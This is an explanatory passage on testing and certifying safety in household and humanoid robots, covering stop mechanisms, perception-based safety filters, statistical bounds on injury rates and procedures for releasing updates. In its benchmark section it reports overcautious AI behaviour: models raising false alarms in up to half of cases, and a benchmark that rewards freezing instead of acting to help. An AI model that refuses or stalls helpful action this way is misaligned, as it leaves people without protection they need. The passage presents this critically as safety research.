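A two-legged robot is safe only while its balance software works, so it cannot stop by cutting its power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. If the robot receives a stop command mid-step, it must first put its foot down. The team surrounded a Unitree G1 humanoid with certified safety equipment, including a light curtain that detects people entering the work area. Established methods can assign a performance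 level to that equipment, but not to the robot's own stop.

Ding and colleagues estimated that the whole system needs at most about 1.1 seconds to stop the robot, but their figures add up to nearly 1.3 seconds if the wireless signal takes as long as the system permits. Some of their 12 tests of lost communication did take 1.3 seconds, though the robot stayed upright in all of them. The standard formula for placing light curtains uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, at which a person covers about 2.1 metres in 1.3 seconds. The distance between person and robot must be larger still to allow for an outstretched hand and the robot's own movement, and many kitchens don't have that much room.

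Software can also estimate whether a stop will succeed. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network on simulated stops so that it could trigger the fallback before a safe stop became impossible. They limited it to a known task and environment, which is a serious restriction in a home. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, built a system that chooses between stopping upright and falling in a controlled way. Its stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated cases and had most difficulty at speeds above 2 to 3 metres per second. The controlled fall only softened the robot's joints, which may protect the robot but would not protect a toddler underneath it.

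A robot can do harm even while standing still if it is holding a dog's leash. Its hand should open if the leash is tight around the dog's neck, but stay closed if the front door is open onto a busy road. No single stop command suits both cases, so the maker should either forbid the robot to hold leashes or use a leash with a link that releases at a set force.

### Protection must stay valid and achievable

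Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, offer a general account of why such protections fail. By open-world safety, they mean that a household robot should keep to its safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, even when it cannot finish the task. They argue that a protection must have two properties throughout the robot's work:

- **Validity:** the limits in force still express the safety requirement, given the present situation and what has happened before.
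- **Viability:** the robot still has a safe way to obey those limits.

A safeguard can fail because the robot misunderstands the scene. In one example, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm never touches the pitcher, so a filter that measures only the distance between them allows the movement, and the cord pulls the pitcher to the floor. If the robot can't see where the cord runs, it should look from another angle or ask someone before moving the lamp.

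Whether an action is valid can also depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later it has to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and may even be marked "cleaned" in the task record, but it could still have paint on it. Tsai and colleagues want the robot to remain barred from using the cloth until it has checked that same cloth.

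Tsai and colleagues' hot-drink example concerns viability. A robot makes the same delivery with an empty container and then a full one, and each time a person steps into its path. The usual stop works with the empty container but throws liquid from the full one towards the person. A gentler stop could prevent both the collision and the spill, but only if it begins sooner. As evidence, Tsai and colleagues cite an earlier version of Hynninen and Kyrki's experiment, which has slightly different figures.

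The two properties affect each other. If the robot detects late that the container is full, it may correct the limit too late to stay within it. Cancelling the task doesn't solve this, because the robot is still holding the drink and has to put it somewhere safe. Tsai and colleagues count an unfinished delivery as a safe result if it ends in a stable state without harm.

Tsai and colleagues argue that even a very capable robot will sometimes reach the limit of its abilities, so greater capability does not remove the need for separate safety work to prevent these accidents. A robot that cannot deliver the drink may still be able to set it down away from people, which is a good reason to design and assess the safe exit separately from the task.

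The paper's proposals are less settled than its diagnosis. It contains no experiments of its own, and its household cases are thought experiments. It assumes that the policy cannot bypass the safety mechanism, but it also calls for filters that update their limits as the situation changes. If a neural network decides those updates, the safety mechanism includes a learned component. A maker could reduce the risk this creates by letting the network only tighten limits. For example, the network could ban the robot from moving the lamp but never raise the maximum force.

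### Filters that interpret the scene

Some filters already consider what the objects in a scene are, as well as how far away they are. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a list of the objects around a robot arm and the object in its hand. The model listed unsafe positions, objects that called for caution, and whether the hand had to stay level. The system turned these answers into barrier functions, which let the arm pass over a laptop with a dry sponge but not with a cup of water. According to Tsai and colleagues, the system also stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

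Tsai and colleagues' main evidence on how such filters fail comes from a system called CORE. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) tested it on a four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory and reported the results in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*. A vision-language model processes the camera image and names areas to avoid, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign. Other software locates those areas, and a barrier function keeps the robot out of them.

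The robot performed three safe and three unsafe tasks five times each. CORE gave the right result in 26 of the 30 trials. It blocked a safe route in two trials and failed to keep the robot out of a forbidden area in another two. All four errors came from misunderstanding the scene or putting the boundary in the wrong place. The barrier function enforced every boundary it received, but 30 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%. A filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none of the 15 unsafe actions.

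This suggests that makers would improve safety more by improving perception than by improving the barrier function. The vision-language model is also slow, taking about 4.1 seconds per picture, and a toddler could walk 4.5 metres in that time. CORE's guarantee also requires the robot to recognise a forbidden area before entering it, but the forbidden area around a running child moves with the child and can reach the robot before the robot recognises it. CORE is therefore better suited to stationary hazards, such as a wet floor.

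In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026) tried to give the robot more time to react by predicting events such as a falling fixture and checking in advance that the robot could still get out of the way. In simulation, 99.3% of runs were safe, compared with 43.3% for a filter that used only the current positions of obstacles. The result is promising, but children's movements are harder to predict than those of falling objects.

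### World models as run-time safeguards

A filter can also use a world model to check the robot's next movement just before the robot makes it. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested how accurate such a model has to be by starting with a perfect one. The robots were simulated, so the filter could try each movement first in an exact copy of the simulator's state.

The policy proposed half a second of movement at a time. If the copy predicted no violation, the robot went ahead. Otherwise, the filter tried 15 alternatives from the same policy and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations. If every option was unsafe, it also tried lifting the hand, either straight up or away from the nearest object. Violations included moving the wrong object by more than 5 mm, tilting a carried object too far and pressing with more than 200 newtons. The 200-newton limit is too high for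 a home because it exceeds ISO's limit for steady pressure on an adult's chest.

On one set of tasks, the share of attempts without a violation rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%. Across the two main groups of benchmarks, safety improved by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points.

Learned models did much worse. The best of them identified the dangerous case about 86% of the time when shown one dangerous and one safe case from different moments. But when the models had to choose between a safe and an unsafe movement at the same moment, they picked the safer one only about 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They could detect that a glass was at risk but could hardly tell which movement would keep it safe. Bolla cautions that few of the training examples contained both safe and unsafe options, so better data might help.

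A typical position error of 3.18 mm also cut the perfect simulator's safety benefit by 70% on one set of tasks and by 34% on another. When the policy's first choice was unsafe, the filter took 5 to 8 seconds on average to find an alternative, but the robot needed an answer every quarter of a second.

A filter that skipped the search through alternatives and tried only the two lifting movements was nearly as safe as the full filter, within 0.8 percentage points on one set of tasks and 3.5 on another. A few well-tested fallback movements may therefore be more useful to a household robot than a large learned model that ranks many options. The filter must still detect when to use them, and lifting a hand does not help if it is holding a full mug under a shelf.

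### Limits set by the maker or the household

The maker and the family can also restrict when, where and how strongly the robot acts. These limits are cruder than a filter, but some work even if the robot detects nothing.

| Limit | What can enforce it | What it depends on | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low force | Weak motors or a fixed force limiter | A force that is safe for the smallest person or animal present | The robot gently hands over something hot, sharp or poisonous |
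| Slow speed | A fixed speed limiter | The heaviest load and the worst arm position | The robot traps a finger or slowly pushes a child over |
| Closed room | A door or gate with a switch | Nobody being inside already | A child finds broken glass there later |
| Set practice hours | A clock that updates cannot change | The family's routine | A toddler wakes up, or a cat is active at night |
| No learning near children or pets | A detector that ends practice | Detecting every child and animal | The robot misses a baby under a blanket |
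| Parent's stop control | A button that works without the policy | The parent watching and reacting in time | The stop comes too late or spills a drink |

A rule against learning while a child is present should also specify which policy the robot uses during that time. If the robot only stops updating its policy when a toddler walks in, it keeps using whatever it learned that morning, which nobody has tested around a toddler. The robot should first secure anything it is carrying and then switch to the last policy that passed the maker's tests.

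The robot should also not treat "no child detected" as proof that no child is there. A safer rule is to require an adult to check the room, in addition to using the gate switch and key from the dishwasher example, and to end practice if a sensor fails. The detectors then provide a second layer of protection, and the first layer remains in place if they miss a child.

Families also need to control who can change the limits. In Tsai and colleagues' example, a homeowner bans the robot from a room and a guest then asks it to fetch something from there. The robot should treat the ban as still in force and tell the guest it cannot carry out the request. A ban stored on the robot's map works only if the robot knows where it is, but a closed door keeps out even a lost robot, unless it has learned to open doors.

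A parent's stop control works best if the robot explores only while the parent holds a button down. Releasing the button should trigger the fallback that suits the load and leave the balance controller running. If the parent takes one second to react and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to brake, a hand moving at 0.46 metres per second travels about half a metre. At 0.06 metres per second, the strictest speed calculated earlier for a child's face, it travels about 7 cm. Supervision is therefore much more useful when the robot is slow. A parent can still hold the button down while looking at a phone, and may not let go until the child cries out.

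## Testing before release and after each update

Before selling a robot with a safety filter, a speed limit and a stop button, the maker needs evidence that these features together keep people safe in ordinary homes. An update to the robot's policy can make much of that evidence out of date. The rarer the harm has to be, the more evidence the maker needs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot injures people at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and each injury is independent of the others. The probability that N hours pass without an injury is then e^(−λN), which falls to 5% when λN is about 3. A tester who records N hours without an injury can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N, because a higher rate would have produced that result less than 5% of the time.

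The rule also works for separate trials, with the number of trials in place of N. In the dishwasher example, 300 trials without a failure meant a failure rate below 1%. Smaller tests can't rule out much higher rates. *LEASH* (2026) describes a safety method for robots that large AI models control. Four models using this method each completed 13 runs on a physical robot without observed harm, but the true rate of harm for each could still be as high as about 21%. A fifth model, Grok 4.7, caused harm in 5 of its 13 runs.

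### Comparing a robot with a table

People accept some risk from furniture, so a maker might try to show that its robot injures young children less often than tables do. For 2024, the CPSC estimated 504.3 table-related injuries per 100,000 children under five. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Each child has 0.005043 such injuries a year on average.
2. A year has 8,760 hours, so the rate is about 5.8 injuries in ten million child-hours.
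3. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 5.2 million hours without an injury.
4. A robot that runs four hours a day works 1,460 hours a year, so the maker needs about 3,600 robots for a year.

This assumes that one child under five is present whenever the robot runs. If a child is there only a quarter of the time, the maker needs about 14,400 robots. It also assumes that the maker hears of every injury serious enough for an emergency department visit, that the test homes resemble the customers' homes, and that the policy stays the same all year.

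The test is harder than it should be because the 8,760 hours in a year include the time children spend asleep, when they rarely run into tables. If all the injuries happened during 12 waking hours a day, the hourly rate for tables would double, and 2.6 million hours would be enough.

A robot that passed with an injury rate just below the table rate could still add about 84 injuries a year per 100,000 children, if each child spent four hours a day near one.

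A good robot could also fail this test. If its true injury rate were half the table rate, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 5.2 million hours without an injury. For a 90% chance, it would have to be about 28 times safer than the tables. A maker can plan a test that allows for one injury, but it would take about 8.2 million hours, or 5,600 robots for a year.

### What an update does to the evidence

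The 5.2 million hours apply to the policy that was running at the time. If the maker updates all 3,600 robots every week, each version runs for only about 100,000 hours. Even with no injuries, that is only enough to show that the rate is below one injury in 33,600 hours, a limit 52 times the table rate.

Injury rates are far harder to bound when robots learn in the home. If every robot changes its own policy each night and each version runs for four hours without injuring anyone, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75 injuries per hour for each version. Pooling hours across robots does not solve this, because a fleet average can hide one dangerous robot.

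Most updates leave most of a robot's behaviour unchanged, so testing every updated robot as if it were new is too strict. But retraining can have side effects, so a maker needs a reason to rely on test results from before the update.

The best reason to count hours run under earlier policies is that the robot has a safety filter that the update does not change, and the maker's claim is about that filter. However, hours are a poor measure here, because the filter is tested only when the policy commands something unsafe. Suppose the filter has blocked 3,000 unsafe commands without a failure, so it fails on fewer than 0.1% of them. If the old policy issued one unsafe command every 100 hours, the filter would fail at most once in 100,000 hours. If the new policy issues one every hour, the same filter could fail as often as once in 1,000 hours. The new policy may also issue kinds of unsafe commands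 that the filter has never had to block.

A filter can also affect the policy. *VLSA* reports that avoiding an obstacle sometimes left a robot arm in positions that were rare in its training data, where it behaved erratically. On the longest tasks, adding the filter lowered the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. The maker therefore has to test each new policy and the filter together, even if the filter has a long record.

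Near misses happen more often than injuries, so counting them gives results sooner. If one near miss in 100 led to an injury, the maker could show that its robots match the table rate with about 52,000 hours free of near misses, which 36 robots could provide in a year. But the maker has to know how often near misses lead to injuries, and an update can change that. A faster policy might halve the number of near misses but make each one five times as likely to cause an injury. The robot's own count also leaves out the worst cases, because a robot that never detected a cat will not record nearly hitting it.

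Conservative Bayesian methods let the maker use earlier evidence without assuming too much from it. The assessor makes one judgement before the trial, such as being 80% confident that the new policy's injury rate is no more than a tenth of the table rate. The method then assumes the worst that fits this judgement. If the assessor is right, the rate is exactly a tenth of the table rate. If the assessor is wrong, it is only just above the table rate, where a problem is hardest to detect. After N hours without an injury, the odds that the robot is safer than the tables are

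(θ / (1 − θ)) × e^((t − g)N)

where θ is the assessor's initial confidence, t is the table rate and g is a tenth of it. For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. With θ at 80%, this takes 3.0 million hours instead of 5.2 million, and with θ at 90% it takes 1.4 million. With θ at 50%, it takes 5.7 million, so a weak judgement saves nothing. The assessor should record the judgement and the reasons for it before the trial starts, because it would be easy to raise θ afterwards until the robot passed.

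### Testing in stages

None of these methods makes it acceptable to collect the first million operating hours around children. By testing in stages, the maker can find the more common failures earlier and at less risk.

| Stage | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Failures in thousands of scenes, including ones too dangerous to stage | Anything the simulator leaves out |
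| Test rooms with dummies, real glasses and liquids | Real forces, spills, falls and stopping distances | How children and animals react |
| Homes with a trained supervisor | Clutter, pets and family habits | Rare accidents, and what happens when nobody is watching |

Tsai and colleagues propose a similar sequence, from simulation to a controlled physical "arena". They suggest keeping the task the same while changing one condition that matters for safety. For example, a robot could hand over a cold glass, a warm one and a dangerously hot one. The three may look identical to a camera, so a robot that treats them alike may need a temperature sensor more than better training. They also suggest carrying the results of one task into the next, so that a gripper contaminated in one task is still contaminated when the robot picks up a cup in the next. Many tests cannot reveal this kind of mistake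 because they reset the scene between tasks.

The maker can also use the simulator to search for failures, by keeping the scenes in which the robot came closest to causing harm and varying them further. This finds more failures than varying scenes at random, but the share of scenes in which the robot fails then can't be used to estimate how often it will fail in a home.

Tsai and colleagues want testers to report outside intervention as a rescue. The main temptation in supervised homes is to count a prevented accident as a success. If a supervisor grabbed the robot's arm 12 times in 1,000 hours, testers should not count all 1,000 hours as safe, because a parent in the next room might not have reached the arm in time.

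### What current benchmarks measure

Makers can take some of these tests from published work. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether vision-language-action models that complete simulated tasks also complete them safely. SafeLIBERO, the set of table-top tasks from *VLSA*, puts obstacles in a robot arm's way. ASIMOV-2.0, from *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), turns NEISS injury accounts into questions for AI models. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has AI models plan household tasks in a simulator and checks whether they take precautions at the right time.

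| Benchmark | Size | What counts against the robot or model | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA-Bench | 24 policies, 58 tasks | Too much force, pushing other objects, tilting or losing hold of a load | Table-top policies with over 90% success were unsafe in 18–28% of attempts; 38–56% of successful kitchen attempts broke a safety rule |
| SafeLIBERO | 32 scenarios, 1,600 attempts | Hitting an obstacle | One policy avoided collisions in 17–19% of attempts without a filter and 69–78% with one |
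| ASIMOV-2.0 | 319 written scenarios, 287 videos, 164 image tasks | Misjudging a danger or ignoring the robot's physical limits | Three leading models averaged 92.3% at naming the likely injury; models ignored physical limits in 38.6–75% of image tasks |
| IS-Bench | 161 scenarios, 388 risks | Leaving out a precaution or taking it too late | GPT-4o finished 81.3% of tasks, but only 33.8% safely; the best model finished 42.5% safely |

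The SafeVLA-Bench results suggest that an update could nearly double a robot's success rate and leave it about as likely to break a safety rule, so success rate alone is a poor basis for approving updates. In one group of five kitchen policies, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe attempts stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%.

When policies moved an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful attempt by every policy involved contact that broke a rule. The task may be impossible without that contact, or the rule may be too strict. Fan and colleagues do not determine which, but a robot maker would have to find out before using the task as a test.

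IS-Bench shows why a safety test should check more than the final state of a room. If a robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the final scene looks fine, so Lu and colleagues checked whether the plate was clean before the apple touched it. When they told GPT-4o exactly which precautions each task required, its safe completion rate rose from 33.8% to 67.5%. Much of the problem was therefore that the model failed to notice the danger.

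ASIMOV-2.0 and IS-Bench tested models from 2025, and newer models do much better on some measures. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark from November, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had harm rates between 0% and 1.3%. But they over-responded in 26% to 49% of cases, and a family may switch off a robot that raises false alarms that often.

A benchmark can also reward the wrong kind of caution. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) presents scenes in which a person could be hurt and the robot should stay still. Safety training reduced one model's rate of unsafe actions from 98.92% to 9.67%. But the benchmark counts any movement above a tiny threshold as unsafe, so a robot that moved a hot pan away from a child would fail.

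### How far a simulated collision stands in for an injury

None of the scenes in SafeVLA-Bench contains a person. The benchmark flags contact forces above 200 newtons, a threshold based loosely on ISO's limits for adults and not intended for certifying hardware. The simulator calculates contact only once per time step, which smooths out short, sharp impacts. On the table-top tasks, the force typically stayed above the threshold for a single control step, so the impacts that exceeded it tended to be the kind the simulator measures least accurately.

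Other benchmarks model damage in more detail. *SafeStage* (2026) describes OopsieVerse, which estimates the harm that impacts, heat and liquids do to objects. These estimates could help a robot maker protect drinking glasses, but they are of little use for judging whether a robot would injure a toddler. Tsai and colleagues likewise warn against presenting measured force or spillage as direct evidence about human injury.

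Small errors in a simulator's physics can greatly affect safety. When the friction in Bolla's copy of the simulator was wrong by 10%, the filter chose a safe movement in only 64% to 69% of the cases where the policy's first choice was unsafe and a safe alternative existed. Spilling water on a kitchen floor changes its friction by far more than 10%.

The problems found in simulation also seem to occur on real robots. In a small trial with a robot arm, Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe. With so few attempts, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 34%.

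Simulated collisions are therefore useful for comparing two versions of a policy and for finding failures to investigate, but they cannot provide the injury rate in the table comparison. They also miss most indirect harm, because it happens after the simulation has ended. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks for robots still mostly use household simulators, so makers will have to produce most of the physical evidence themselves.

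### A release procedure for updates

Suppose a maker has 5,000 tidying robots in homes and has trained a new policy that clears dining tables 20% faster. The engineers do not know that it saves time by pushing chairs aside and leaving them there, sometimes under a window. A careful release would go like this:

1. Freeze the new version so that nobody can change it during testing.
2. Run regression tests, which compare it with the old version in the same scenes.
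3. Check whether the change requires a new hazard analysis.
4. Try the version on a few robots, then gradually on more.
5. Keep the old version ready so that the maker can roll back to it.
6. Log what the robots do, and review every incident.

Freezing the version works only if it covers everything that affects the robot's behaviour, including the neural network, camera settings, speed limits and any model the robot uses over the internet. If an outside supplier updates that model, the robot changes even though the maker has released nothing. The maker also cannot use the supplier's safety claims as its own. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and responding to people nearby. However, in *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not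 to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company also describes the models' ability to stop when they detect a person as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Regression tests need not be slow. *Inspect Robots* (2026) presents a set of reusable test components and reports that each of two small benchmarks took less than two days to set up and run. Total failure counts can hide new dangers. If the old policy fails 10 scenes out of 1,000 and the new one fails 8, the update looks like an improvement, but those 8 may include a scene with a toddler that the old policy handled safely. The maker should block an update that newly fails any scene with a severe possible outcome. It should also score unfinished attempts for safety, because in SafeVLA-Bench 58% of failed attempts broke a safety rule,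 compared with 22% of successful ones.

Training a robot on a safety test makes the test weaker. Fan and colleagues retrained a policy on their own safety labels, and the share of safe attempts rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while success fell slightly. The policy improved on the rules behind those labels, but this result doesn't measure how it handles hazards the rules omit. In the dining-room example, no rule covers where the chairs end up, so the new policy passes.

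The hazard analysis should catch the chairs, but only if something prompts the maker to repeat it. A new task, room, tool, sensor or reward is an obvious trigger. Here the engineers would probably describe the update as a speed improvement and skip the analysis, so measured behaviour is a better trigger than their description. If the old policy moved 2 chairs per 100 hours and the new one moves 40, the maker should find out why. The maker should also investigate any large change in how often the safety filter intervenes. Fewer interventions may mean that the policy is safer, or that the filter has stopped detecting people. But too many triggers can be as bad as too few. If the maker tracks 100 measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, every update will set off about five false alarms on average, and staff may learn to ignore them.

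Testing 50 robots for four hours a day over two weeks gives 2,800 hours of use. That trial has a 94% chance of revealing a problem that happens once in 1,000 hours, but less than a 3% chance of revealing an injury that happens once in 100,000 hours. After full release, the fleet runs 20,000 hours a day, so that injury would happen about every five days. The trial can also miss dangers because of which homes it includes. If the volunteers are mostly employees without young children, it probably won't reveal the danger of leaving a chair under a window, where a child could climb it.

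Rolling back an update may bring back a fault that the update fixed, and the old version may not work with a newly replaced sensor. Some robots will be offline when the order goes out, and others will have to put down what they are holding before they switch. A rollback also does not undo changes the robots have made to a room, so in this case the maker would have to ask 5,000 families to check the position of their chairs.

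Whether or not the law requires it, logs should record which version was running, how long the robot worked near children, when the filter intervened and when a person took over. A log that saves data only after a collision would contain nothing about the chair, because the robot was charging when the child fell. The maker needs a record of what the robot moved and where it left it, and should keep that record long enough for a family to report an accident. Because the record also describes family life in detail, parents should know what it contains and who can see it.

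Incident reviews often lead to fixes that are too narrow. If a robot leaves a chair under a window, for example, the maker could add a test for that scene and retrain the policy until it passes, but the robot might then leave a stool beside the stove. Reviewers should identify the range of climbable objects the robot could leave within a child's reach and add test scenes that cover them. They should also check why each earlier step missed the problem. "The parent should have been watching" is not an adequate finding if the maker sold the robot to work while parents were busy.

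### When the robot writes its own update

A maker cannot run a two-week trial on a policy that changes every night. The maker can keep each new version inactive until automatic tests have finished, but those tests will be short and will not cover recent changes in the home, such as a new puppy.

The maker can instead test the learning process before sale. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses a suitable design, in which AI agents gain experience from 269 harmless household tasks and then face 269 different, hazardous ones. A robot maker could run its learning process for several simulated months in each of 300 different homes, then test every resulting policy in dangerous scenes. If all 300 policies passed, the maker could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such homes would produce a policy that fails those scenes.

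This kind of evidence suits in-home learning because it covers policies that do not exist yet. But the simulated homes may not resemble real ones, and in a fleet of 10,000 robots, 1% is still 100 homes. Families in those homes would depend on the robot's fixed limits.
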